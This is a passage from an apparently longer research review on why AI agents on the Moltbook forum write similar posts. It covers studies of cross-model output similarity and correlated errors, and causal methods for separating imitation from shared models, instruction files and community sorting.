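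A mixture of models reduces repetition only if the models tend to write different things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests, chosen from about 26,000 that people had sent to a chatbot. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness, and compared the answers by embedding similarity.

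The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Answers from the same model were even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request.

For scale, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured the similarity between answers to the same request that used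 different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models.

Some of the effect remained. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

For motifs, counting the ideas themselves is more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used another model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. Some answers contained more than one image. At that rate, if 37,000 agents each wrote a metaphor about time, nearly 30,000 would mention a river.

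Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most motifs would probably be less concentrated. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use the "human" answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Rewording the request could also lower the share of answers with the most common idea. The most effective rewordings, which included telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, lowered it from 48% to about 35%, not counting answers that the labelling model couldn't classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A distinctive personality file might therefore make an agent somewhat less predictable, but the effect on the forum would be smaller if thousands of owners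 used the same file.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence that two models are alike than agreement on a right one, because two very different models may both answer that Paris is the capital of France. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and from a Hugging Face leaderboard of open models.

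| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have if their errors were random. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction.

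They then checked which features of a pair of models predicted agreement. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same basic architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Their figures imply that two HELM models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the same difference added about 5 points.

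If the HELM pattern also holds for forum posts, mixing models from several companies will add less variety to a forum as those models improve. But picking one of three wrong answers is very different from inventing a joke, and these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why would rival companies' models agree?

Jiang and colleagues suggest several reasons but say that companies disclose too little about training to settle the question. The simplest is that companies train their models on much of the same public internet. Training makes a model likely to continue a text the way similar texts continued, so if human writers often compare time to a river, each company's model can learn the comparison separately.

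Models can share gaps in knowledge as well as habits. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses how every model trained on the same data may fail on members of a rare group if the data contain no examples from that group. Retraining with different random settings doesn't help, because the data still lack those examples. For the same reason, agents on different models might all know the famous jokes about lobsters and miss the same obscure ones.

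Tuning could narrow the range further. After the initial training, companies adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, often using a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell any of ten jokes, and tuning multiplies the odds of one of them by seven. That joke's share rises from 10% to 44%, even if people like all ten equally. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good, so a reward model could plausibly score one joke above others that people like just as much. If different companies' reward models tended to give the same jokes higher scores, their tuned models would tell the same jokes more often. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models tuned on human feedback gave less varied answers.

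Models may also pick up phrases from one another through training. A developer can train a new model on an older model's answers, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting web pages that an AI wrote. This copying happens before either model runs an agent on the forum, so it acts as a common cause of similar posts there.

In Kim and colleagues' data, when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An undisclosed link seems likely, but we can't tell from the answers what it is.

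None of these studies trained models that differed in only one of these respects, so they can't show how much each contributes.

### How much agreement is too much?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that researchers can make a monoculture appear or disappear by changing the baseline or the set of questions and models. They are partly criticizing their own field, since Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors* and Raghavan co-wrote the original model of monoculture.

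A common baseline uses only the two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂. If their results are independent, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

> p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two hypothetical models do not influence each other and share no quirks. Both always get easy questions right and get hard ones right half the time, at random.

| Questions in the test | Accuracy of each model | Actual agreement | Baseline | Apparent excess |
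|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Hard only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half easy, half hard | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |

The apparent monoculture in the mixed test comes entirely from treating all questions as equally hard. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to an analysis of the two leaderboards, most of the excess correlations between models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

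That doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the calculation attributes it to the difficulty of the question. They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which looked almost independent. The correlation between them emerged only as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, where the remaining pattern followed who had built the models, but that the HELM data are inconclusive.

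A missing baseline can also make a large number look more impressive than it is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

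But subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlated by itself. Imagine two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without consulting the other. If half the questions turn out to be yes, the correlation between their errors is

> variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

The three models forecast much better than random numbers would, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them either. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need forecasters of similar skill answering the same questions.

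The objection matters less when the question is whether agents copied a motif. A joke may be common because models are unusually alike or because almost any writer would think of it, but either way agents would make it without reading one another. To detect copying, researchers need to know how often agents would write the motif with the same instructions but no access to other agents' posts. They can estimate that rate without deciding whether it is "too high".

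The choice of motifs still matters, because people usually investigate one after it has turned up surprisingly often. Among 1,000 motifs that each average 37 uses a round, about one will reach 57 in any given round by chance. An observer who picks out that motif and compares its count with the average will mistake chance variation for a cascade.

### The text that every agent loads

Agents running on different models can load the same files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default personality file, tells the agent to have opinions and to find things amusing or boring. It also tells the agent to skip phrases such as "Great question!", so shared text can remove a motif from thousands of accounts as well as add one. OpenClaw Launchpad's *OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide* quotes more of the template, including "These files are your memory" and "This file is yours to evolve." An agent that has loaded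 those lines already has a reason to write about memory and change when it opens the forum.

The software also gives agents the same problems. Astral Codex Ten describes an early post about forgetting in which an agent shared its tips for coping and asked whether others had found better ones. Every agent that runs long enough fills its context window, so many agents could raise the subject independently.

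Moltbook's sign-up instructions may explain one of the site's best-known phrases, "my human", which according to Greyling appeared in 9.4% of messages in an early sample. A copy of the skill file on mcp.directory contains instructions that every agent must "get claimed by their human" and should send "your human" a link. An agent only has to change "your" to "my" to produce the phrase. But it may also have read the phrase in dozens of posts before writing it, and we can't tell from the overall percentage which source mattered more.

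The names Moltbot and Moltbook similarly suggest lobster jokes, and even the sample verification code in the skill file begins with "reef". An agent can therefore have the material for these jokes in its context window before it reads any posts.

Agents that never met write the most similar posts when their instructions specify the exact text. A token-minting post works only if it contains the right code, so agents that follow the protocol write near-identical posts whether or not they have seen anyone else's.

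### Events that reach every agent

A base model's training ends before its release, so an agent can learn about today's news only through its context window. The news might come from its owner, a web search, a change to its software or the forum itself. Only the last of these requires the agent to read another agent's post.

Changes to Moltbook can also affect agents directly. After the site introduced arithmetic puzzles on 25 February, an agent could encounter one by trying to comment. If many agents complained about arithmetic the next day, they could have done so without reading each other's complaints.

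The complaints about mbc-20, the token-minting protocol, are a less clear-cut case. The agents that complained had probably seen minting posts in their feeds, but they needn't have read any other complaints, since the flood of minting posts could have prompted each complaint independently. Tests for copying therefore have to establish whether an agent had seen the particular motif it used, not just whether it had been reading the forum.

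### Is Moltbook more repetitive than Reddit?

Rohit Krishnan compared Moltbook with Reddit within days of Moltbook's launch, in a paper whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *Moltbook vs. Reddit* (2026). The comparison used 15,051 messages from each site, matched for length. The Reddit messages dated from April 2019, before chatbots were common.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with an exact duplicate | 36.3% | 0.29% |
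| Different words as a share of all words | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| Entropy of single words | 11.44 bits | 12.25 bits |
| Messages in the ten most common topic groups | 10.7% | 0.28% |

Entropy measures how evenly a text uses different words. A text with 11.44 bits of entropy is as unpredictable, word by word, as one that uses about 2,800 words equally often. At 12.25 bits, the equivalent is about 4,900 words. Each topic group contains messages that share the same three most distinctive words. The last row leaves out messages that were too short to classify.

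These gaps are large, but they reflect all causes together, including single accounts that posted the same thing many times. Moltbook was also a few days old, and most of its agents were using the same new software, so they had an obvious subject in common.

Agents also share a general style. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that words on Moltbook were 14% to 17% longer on average than on Reddit. It also found that the writing was more formal, less like personal storytelling, and less likely to express either doubt or certainty. A shared style makes texts more alike even when they have no phrases in common.

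*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) offers some evidence on whether a mixture of agents helps. The study simulated Reddit discussions with agents on a single model, first without personas and then with personas based on real Reddit users. The table compares the average similarity between comments in these simulations with the figures for Moltbook and for human discussions on Reddit.

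| Discussion | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 0.541 |
| One model, with personas | 0.458 |
| Moltbook | 0.321 |
| People on Reddit | 0.225 |

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute Moltbook's greater variety to its mixture of models. That may be right, but Moltbook's agents also have different owners, files and topics. The simulated agents read earlier comments before adding their own, so some of their similarity may come from imitation rather than from their shared model.

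Reading others' comments can also make writers less alike. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a four-day experiment with 221 students across nine discussion threads, with or without AI agents taking part. The average similarity among the students' own comments was 0.40 in the discussions without agents and about 0.30 in those with them. Low similarity on a forum therefore doesn't prove that its members don't influence one another.

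## How can copying be told apart from a common cause?

Agents on Moltbook often call their owner "my human". Holtz counted the phrase in 12,026 early messages (9.4%) and describes it as a cultural norm that seems to have emerged there. That would mean agents picked it up by reading one another. But most of them ran on Clawdbot, whose default *USER.md* file is headed "About Your Human", so each agent could also have got the phrase from that file independently. Holtz didn't test either explanation.

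### The arrows that lead to a motif

Suppose an agent writes "my human" in a post. Several things could have contributed, and it helps to picture each as an arrow pointing at the post:

- The base model may have learned the phrase in training. People who post in the voice of their cat or dog also write "my human".
- The scaffold may have put similar words in the context window.
- An outside event may have raised the subject, such as a news story about agents that many owners mentioned to theirs.
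- The community may call for it, as a submolt for stories about owners would.
- The agent may have just read the phrase in another agent's post.

Only the last arrow represents contagion. A human operator can influence the post through the scaffold by editing its files, or bypass all five arrows by dictating the post.

Copying is hard to tell apart from a common cause because an agent's model and files affect which submolts it joins, and its submolts affect which posts it reads. An agent whose files say a lot about its owner may be more likely both to write "my human" and to read it. Agents that read the phrase more would then also use it more, even if reading it had no effect.

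### Why timing and clustering don't settle it

As with the lobster jokes, a phrase can seem to catch on just because the forum is growing. Holtz's data contain 44 posts from 28 January, about 400 from the next day and about 7,400 from the day after. If a constant 9.4% of posts used "my human", the phrase would appear in about 4 posts on the first day, 38 on the second and 700 on the third.

Clustering can mislead in the same way. Imagine two equally busy submolts. Agents in the first all have the default file and write "my human" in 20% of their posts. Agents in the second have a different file and write it in 2%. Before posting, each agent reads one random post from its own submolt, but this doesn't affect what it writes. Agents that have just read the phrase use it in 18.4% of their posts, and the others in 10.1%, because most of those that read it are in the first submolt. An observer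 who saw only these percentages might conclude that reading the phrase nearly doubles its use.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named a deeper version of this difficulty the reflection problem. The journal version appeared in 1993. Suppose that an agent's rate of using a phrase depends partly on the average rate in its community. In the simplest case, where every member has the same tendencies, the community's average m must satisfy

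> m = βm + c, so m = c ÷ (1 − β)

Here β is the strength of copying, and c is the rate that all other causes would produce alone. A community that uses "my human" in an average of 20% of its posts could have no copying and a c of 20%, a β of 0.5 and a c of 10%, or a β of 0.9 and a c of 2%.

Comparing many communities doesn't automatically distinguish copying from a common cause. If a researcher predicts each agent's use of a meme from the average of its own group, the estimated effect of the group is always exactly 1, even if the groups are based on the first letter of the agents' names, because the average is calculated from the members' own use. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, compares this to watching a person and their reflection move almost simultaneously and asking which one causes the other's movement.

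Manski also separates copying from what he calls contextual interactions, in which people respond to what their group's members are like rather than what they do. For example, an agent surrounded by household assistants might talk more about its owner, and so write "my human" more often, even if none of them used the phrase.

Time order can show the direction of any influence, since today's posts can't affect yesterday's. But Manski points out that this works only if the researcher already knows how long the influence takes. On Moltbook, an agent might respond to a post from a minute ago or to one that had been in the hot feed for 17 days. The researcher also has to know who belongs to whose group, which on Moltbook means knowing which agents read which posts.

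### Why hidden similarity looks like contagion

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) begins with the parent's question "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" A boy called Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. But the two might also have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same thrill-seeking might make them both jump. Or they might both jump because the bridge is collapsing.

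Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas proved that if the similarity is hidden and also affects behaviour, data on ties and behaviour can't generally separate it from contagion. For two agents that are in contact because their files are alike, the argument has three steps:

1. The first agent's use of "my human" yesterday is a clue to what its files contain.
2. Because the two agents are in contact, the first agent's files are a clue to the second's.
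3. The second agent's files affect whether it writes "my human" today.

The first agent's post therefore predicts the second's, whether or not the second agent copied anything. This remains true even if the analysis includes more of each agent's past posts or assumes that all the effects are linear.

A popular method for telling copying from a common cause used one-way ties. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared environment should affect both equally. Moltbook has many one-way ties, since only about 20% of the reply links in Holtz's data ran in both directions. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times with no influence, and in about 77% of the runs the estimated influence was still stronger from the named person to the one who named them than the reverse. People in the simulation preferred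 to name friends with average values of the hidden trait, so those who were named differed systematically from those who named them.

Contagion can also be mistaken for an effect of the agents' own traits. In a second simulation, people copied randomly chosen neighbours, and their traits had no effect on their choices. Because similar people were neighbours, one type of person still came to prefer one option, and the preference sometimes reversed during a single run. If agents running on Claude mostly read one another's posts, they could also come to favour a phrase that the model has no tendency to write.

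Despite the proof, researchers can tell copying from a common cause if they measure either the hidden traits that affect what agents write or those that affect which agents come into contact. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) showed that the pattern of ties can sometimes reveal enough about the hidden traits to do this, provided that the network formed in one of two specified ways. Moltbook's ties are poorly suited to this method because the median agent in Holtz's reply network had replied to only one other agent.

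### Comparing agents that resemble each other

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, tried to measure the similarity directly. They studied how Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007, spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt it within two days of each other as they would have been with random adoption dates, a pattern many researchers would have counted as influence.

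Aral and colleagues instead compared users who were about equally likely to have a friend on the service:

1. From 46 characteristics, such as age, location, phone and browsing habits, they estimated each user's chance of having a friend who had adopted.
2. They paired each user who had such a friend with one who didn't but whose estimated chance was nearly the same, and dropped pairs that matched badly.
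3. They compared how many users in each group adopted the service.

In the first two weeks, users with at least one adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users without one, but only about three times as likely as matched users. Over the whole period, influence could account for at most 49.8% of the adoptions by people with adopter friends. Simpler comparisons overestimated influence by 300% to 700%, and the error was largest at the start, when the adopters were most alike. Studies of early Moltbook might make the same error, because its users were enthusiasts who had just installed the same software.

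The 49.8% is an upper limit because the method assumes that the 46 characteristics capture everything that affects both friendship and adoption. If friends shared a taste that Yahoo's data missed, or saw the same advertisement, the method would count the effect as influence. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) matched users on preferences inferred from their earlier choices. In its data, this reduced the estimate of influence significantly more than matching on observable characteristics did.

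On Moltbook, researchers could match agents by joining date, submolts, self-description and earlier posts. They couldn't match them by base model or instruction files, although an agent's earlier writing would reflect both to some extent. A larger problem is that few agents are unexposed. If 9.4% of posts contain "my human", an agent that loads 15 random posts has a 23% chance of seeing none with the phrase. After three such visits, its chance of still being unexposed is about 1%.

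Shalizi and Thomas also describe a check that Elwert and Christakis used in 2008, which estimates the apparent influence of someone who can't have had any. On Moltbook, this could be an agent in the same submolt that posted a few seconds too late to influence the agent being studied. If the late post's use of "my human" predicts the studied agent's use just as well as an earlier post's does, similarity between the agents probably explains both correlations.

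*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) tracked how masculine or feminine agents' writing was, and whether it moved towards that of the agents they followed. Estimated influence was close to zero early on but positive between weeks 33 and 48. These results suggest that agents first chose to follow similar agents and later became more like them. The effect was modest, and the estimates depend on the assumption that the statistical model accounted for hidden similarities between agents.

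### Tests that can separate them

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) concludes that researchers generally can't control for every source of similarity unless they have a great deal of control over data collection. Someone who runs their own agents has that control. They know each agent's model, files and feed. They can also run the same agent twice, which is impossible with people, by copying its files, starting both copies from the same state, and giving them feeds that differ by one phrase. They need to repeat this many times because models' outputs vary.

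The table gives what copying and a shared model or file would each predict for "my human".

| Test | If agents copy the phrase | If a shared model or file produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random which agents see it | Those that saw it use it more | Both groups use it equally |
| Run the same agents with no feed | Use falls | Use stays the same |
| Put an invented marker in the feed | The marker turns up in their posts | The marker never turns up |
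| Compare base models with no feed | No model uses it | Use depends on the model or the file |
| Match exposed agents with similar unexposed ones | Exposed agents use it more | Both use it equally |
| Remove the posts that contain it | Use declines | Use continues |

Explanations other than copying would produce different patterns. If a news story prompted the phrase, agents that received the story would use the phrase even without a feed, and use would fade as the story did. If an operator dictated the phrase, most uses would come from that operator's accounts. Under sorting, a submolt's rate of use could rise while each agent's own rate stayed flat. Researchers can check for this by following the same agents over time.

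The strongest test is to choose at random which agents read a phrase, so that an agent's files and model can't influence whether it sees the phrase. Ideally, one group would read posts containing "my human" and the other would read the same posts with "my owner" instead. If 9.4% of posts usually contain "my human" and each group has 1,000 agents writing one post apiece, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 2.6 percentage points between the groups. Each group would need its own copy of the forum, because otherwise the second group would soon read the first group's posts.

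Whether agents copy a post may also depend on who wrote it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) summarises experiments in which models adopted wrong answers more often from sources that resembled them. Copying may therefore be strongest between similar agents, where common causes are also strongest. An experiment with only one kind of author could miss this pattern.

Running agents without a feed measures c in Manski's equation. If the rate were 9.4% with a feed and 7.5% without one, β would be 1 − 7.5 ÷ 9.4, or about 0.2. But an empty feed removes the other posts' subjects as well as their wording. An agent that has just read about owners is more likely to write about its own owner, and so to need a word for that person, even if it isn't copying the wording. Changing only the phrase in the feed's posts avoids this problem.

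A researcher could also vary the file, giving half the agents one that refers to "your human" and half one that refers to "your user". Half of each group would read posts with "my human", and the other half would read posts with "my user". If only the file matters, the posts will make no difference. If copying alone is enough, agents with the "your user" file will start writing "my human" after reading it in posts. If the phrase becomes common only among agents that have the "your human" file and also read "my human" posts, then the file makes agents more likely to copy, and it would be wrong to assign either cause a fixed share.

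Agents wouldn't normally use an invented marker at all, so even a few uses are good evidence of copying, as with the new labels on the public wiki. But a nonsense word may spread less easily than a natural phrase, since a crowd couldn't sway the models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test towards words far in meaning from their usual ones. A phrase such as "my steward" would therefore be a fairer marker here than a random string of letters. Its spread would still only show how readily agents copy a new name for their owners, not how many of them copied "my human".

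Comparing base models is useful only if the agents haven't been reading one another, because copying can make models appear to have preferences they don't have, as in Shalizi and Thomas's second simulation. The agents must also have identical files. If every model writes "my human" with the default file and none does without it, the file is the cause. If only some models write it with the file, differences between the models matter too. This comparison is impossible if all the agents run on the same base model.

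Removing the source is like holding Joey back from the bridge. If Ian was following him, Ian becomes less likely to jump, but if the bridge is collapsing, Ian jumps anyway. Deleting the first forum post to use a phrase may change little if hundreds of other posts already contain it, or if an agent has saved it in a memory file. For a phrase as common as "my human", the researcher would have to filter out every post that contains it and then wait. A decline in the phrase's use would be evidence of copying only if the agents' instructions stayed the same in the meantime.

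### What the early record rules out

The dates show that "my human" didn't begin as a custom among Moltbook's agents. A stored copy of Clawdbot's file on the owner, which has a heading about "your human", dates from 12 January 2026, more than two weeks before the site opened. The same heading is still in OpenClaw's *USER template*. Dube and colleagues found that the software loads this file before the agent reads any posts, so an agent with the default file had already read "your human" by then.

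Moltbook's sign-up instructions also contain the phrase "your human", which may have been added after the launch. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes an example from a version of the skill file online between April and July. The parts that Willison copied on 30 January don't include the phrase. The 41 archived snapshots behind *Form Without Function* begin on the same day, so they could show whether it was already there.

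The earliest posters also had little to copy. Lewis examined the site's seventh post, from the evening of 28 January, in which an agent called Dominus wrote "I surprise my human sometimes". At most six earlier posts in the archive, plus any comments on them, could have supplied the phrase. Lewis also argues that agents couldn't have learned about Moltbook in training during its first week, because no major model changed between the launch and 5 February. This helps rule out training as a source of motifs about the site itself, but not as a source of "my human", which is older than Moltbook.

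Copying may still have helped make the phrase so common. The default file could have produced the whole 9.4% rate, or it could have produced a rate of 3% that imitation then raised to 9.4%.

Exact duplicates may also account for part of the percentage. Holtz's data contained about 44,000 of them, more than three times the number of messages containing "my human", and the count of the phrase included them. A script that posted one sentence thousands of times could have inflated the percentage. If agents got the phrase from a shared file, it should appear in messages that otherwise differ, as it does in the examples that Willison and Lewis quote. In one, an agent reports that "my human gave me hands" by letting it control a phone. A few examples can't show how often the phrase appeared in duplicates rather than in distinct messages, but counting distinct messages and accounts would.

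The public data could also narrow the range of estimates for copying's effect. The share of posts with "my human" should have been close to its later level from the start if the default file was the main cause, but should have begun low and risen as more examples appeared if copying was. The 400 or so posts from 29 January, the day before the rush of newcomers, are enough to estimate that day's share to within about three percentage points. If the share stayed flat, copying could have had little effect. A rising share would be harder to interpret, because the newcomers may have used different models and files.

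## Do communities converge by adaptation or by sorting?

The posts in a submolt may grow more alike because its agents adapt, changing how they write to match one another, or because of sorting, in which similar agents join and stay. *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, by Li and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to tell the two apart on Moltbook. They conclude that sorting explains most of the convergence. They also found that conforming posts scored slightly higher.

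### Which submolts grew more alike?

Li and colleagues used a later release of the public archive, covering 27 January to 6 May 2026. They left out m/general and kept every submolt with at least 50 agents, 500 posts, eight active weeks and an average of half a comment per post. That gave them 42 submolts with 377,018 posts. They report 18 weeks of data, but those dates span only 15 calendar weeks, so either the dates or the week count must be wrong.

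For each submolt and week, they averaged the embedding similarity of all pairs of posts:

> C = [2 ÷ n(n − 1)] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

n is the number of posts, eᵢ is the vector that stands for post i, and the sum runs over every pair. C is 1 if all the posts have the same vector and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers then fitted a straight line through each submolt's weekly values. A rising line means that the posts converged.

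C rose in 23 submolts, but only 12 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for 42 tests. Eight submolts became significantly less uniform. The table shows the three fastest changes in each direction.

| Submolt | Agents | First posted in the second half of the period | Change in C per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/usdc | 1,209 | 2% | +0.045 |
| m/agentinfrastructure | 97 | 18% | +0.022 |
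| m/dev | 213 | 29% | +0.017 |
| m/memory | 1,352 | 72% | −0.006 |
| m/emergence | 727 | 52% | −0.006 |
| m/introductions | 10,847 | 34% | −0.007 |

The average change was +0.004 a week, and m/usdc alone accounted for about 30% of it. In the median submolt, C rose by only about 0.03 over the whole period. Random samples of posts from all 42 submolts became less alike, by 0.003 a week, so the site as a whole grew more varied while some of its communities grew more uniform. Smaller submolts tended to converge faster, though size explained only 11% of the differences.

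C compares posts rather than agents, so a single account that repeats itself can raise C. In m/usdc, the fitted line rises by more than 0.7, which is most of the distance between unrelated and identical posts. A few accounts posting nearly the same text would explain this rise better than a community gradually developing a style.

### Did the submolts' vocabularies drift apart?

Li and colleagues also counted how often each submolt used each of 10,000 common words every week. They compared the submolts in pairs by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

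> JSD = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) ÷ 2

P and Q are the two submolts' word frequencies, and H is entropy (how evenly the words are used). The divergence is zero if the frequencies match and highest if the submolts share no words. For example, if one submolt's words are half "reef" and half "code", and the other's are half "code" and half "token", each submolt has an entropy of 1 bit and their blend has 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.5.

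The average divergence over all 861 pairs rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last. Divergence increased in 816 pairs, and the increase was significant in 443 of them.

Some of that increase could come from shrinking samples. Two small samples of the same language differ by chance, and the formula counts this difference as divergence. A submolt with fewer posts in May than in February would therefore seem to drift away from all the others. The researchers did not equalise the number of words, and Moltbook had far fewer active agents after its launch than during it.

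### Did long-standing members change?

Neither measure shows whether any individual agent changed. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the convergence analysis with only the agents that had been active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents had the most time to adapt, so they should have converged most if adaptation was the cause. In the 31 submolts with enough of these agents to analyze, most of the trend lines were flat or falling. None of the submolts that had converged overall showed a significant rise among these agents.

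This is good evidence against slow, lasting adaptation, and it agrees with Li, Li and Zhou's finding that votes and conversations had no visible effect on later posts. But adaptation can happen too early for this test to detect. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language and society, describes two beer-review forums whose members first adopted the community's language and later stopped adapting. A line fitted over ten or more weeks could miss most of this early change.

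An agent could also imitate its feed at every visit and forget it afterwards. Its posts would then resemble the others as much in week 2 as in week 12. This copying would raise C but not make it increase over time, so the test can't rule it out.

### Do newcomers already fit in?

Li and colleagues also studied agents that first posted after week 4. They compared each newcomer's first post with the average of the posts in the submolt it had joined, and with the average of a different submolt picked at random. Across 21,849 pairings of a newcomer with a submolt, the mean similarity was 0.47 for the chosen submolt and 0.34 for the random one. The chosen submolt was the closer match in 41 of the 42 communities.

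However, a first post isn't a sample of how an agent wrote before it arrived, because the agent may have read the submolt's posts first. In m/usdc, where newcomers matched their community best, there was a contest in early February. Its skill file for entrants, ClawHub's *USDC Hackathon*, tells agents to browse existing submissions before deciding what to build. It also prescribes the start of the title and six headings for the post. Agents that followed the file would have produced similar first posts without any sorting, although the organiser's account, Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026), reports that most posts broke the contest's rules.

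An agent can choose a topic to match a submolt's name without reading any posts. One with no particular interest in security will probably still write about security in m/cybersecurity. To show that an agent was already a natural fit for a submolt, researchers would need to compare the submolt with what the agent wrote elsewhere.

Li and colleagues checked whether agents' public self-descriptions could explain the match. Similarity between an agent's description and the submolt accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts fitted the submolt. Agents with generic descriptions, such as "An autonomous agent powered by AI", still matched their chosen submolt better than a random one, by 0.10. But the archive doesn't contain agents' instructions, which can differ from their public descriptions. An owner could have sorted an agent into a submolt by telling it, for example, to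 discuss trading in m/trading.

*Form Without Function* found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile, which seems to contradict attraction. However, most profiles contain little beyond "AI assistant", and most posts went to m/general, which has no topic to match. The study also classified 92.5% of submolts with enough posts as mixtures of nearly every topic. A submolt can contain many topics and still differ from its neighbours in the proportions of those topics, so both studies could be right.

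A larger problem is that newcomers can fit better than chance and still make a submolt less uniform. What matters is whether they are closer to its average than the posts already there. For a large set of posts, the typical similarity to the average is about √C. A newcomer at 0.47 is therefore closer than the existing posts only if

> √C < 0.47, so C < 0.22

Above that level, typical newcomers make the community less uniform. Li and colleagues compare newcomers with random submolts but not with existing members. They found that submolts with a larger share of late arrivals converged less, which is hard to explain if newcomers drive the convergence. They suggest that a stable core of members helps a common style form, but their analysis of long-standing members found no sign that the core was converging.

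### Do agents that fit in stay longer?

Sorting can also work through departures. Li and colleagues split 12,140 agents with at least three posts into those that conformed more than the median for their submolt and those that conformed less. The more conforming agents stayed two days longer on average (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40) and posted more often (8.1 posts a week compared with 6.8).

If equal numbers of both kinds arrive and stay for those lengths of time, the conforming ones make up 52% of active agents and, at those posting rates, write about 56% of the posts. This would tilt a submolt slightly towards its usual style, but it wouldn't continue to increase similarity once the mix had settled.

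The study's measure of conformity may even have produced the difference in posting rates. A post's conformity is its similarity to the average of all other posts in the same submolt that week, including other posts by the same agent. An agent that publishes 50 near-identical posts therefore pulls the average towards its own posts and counts as conforming.

It's also unclear why an agent whose writing didn't fit a community would leave it. *Form Without Function* found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting and commenting at least two days before the study's 40-day record ended. Many may have stopped because their owners lost interest or quit paying for the model.

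### Did votes reward conformity?

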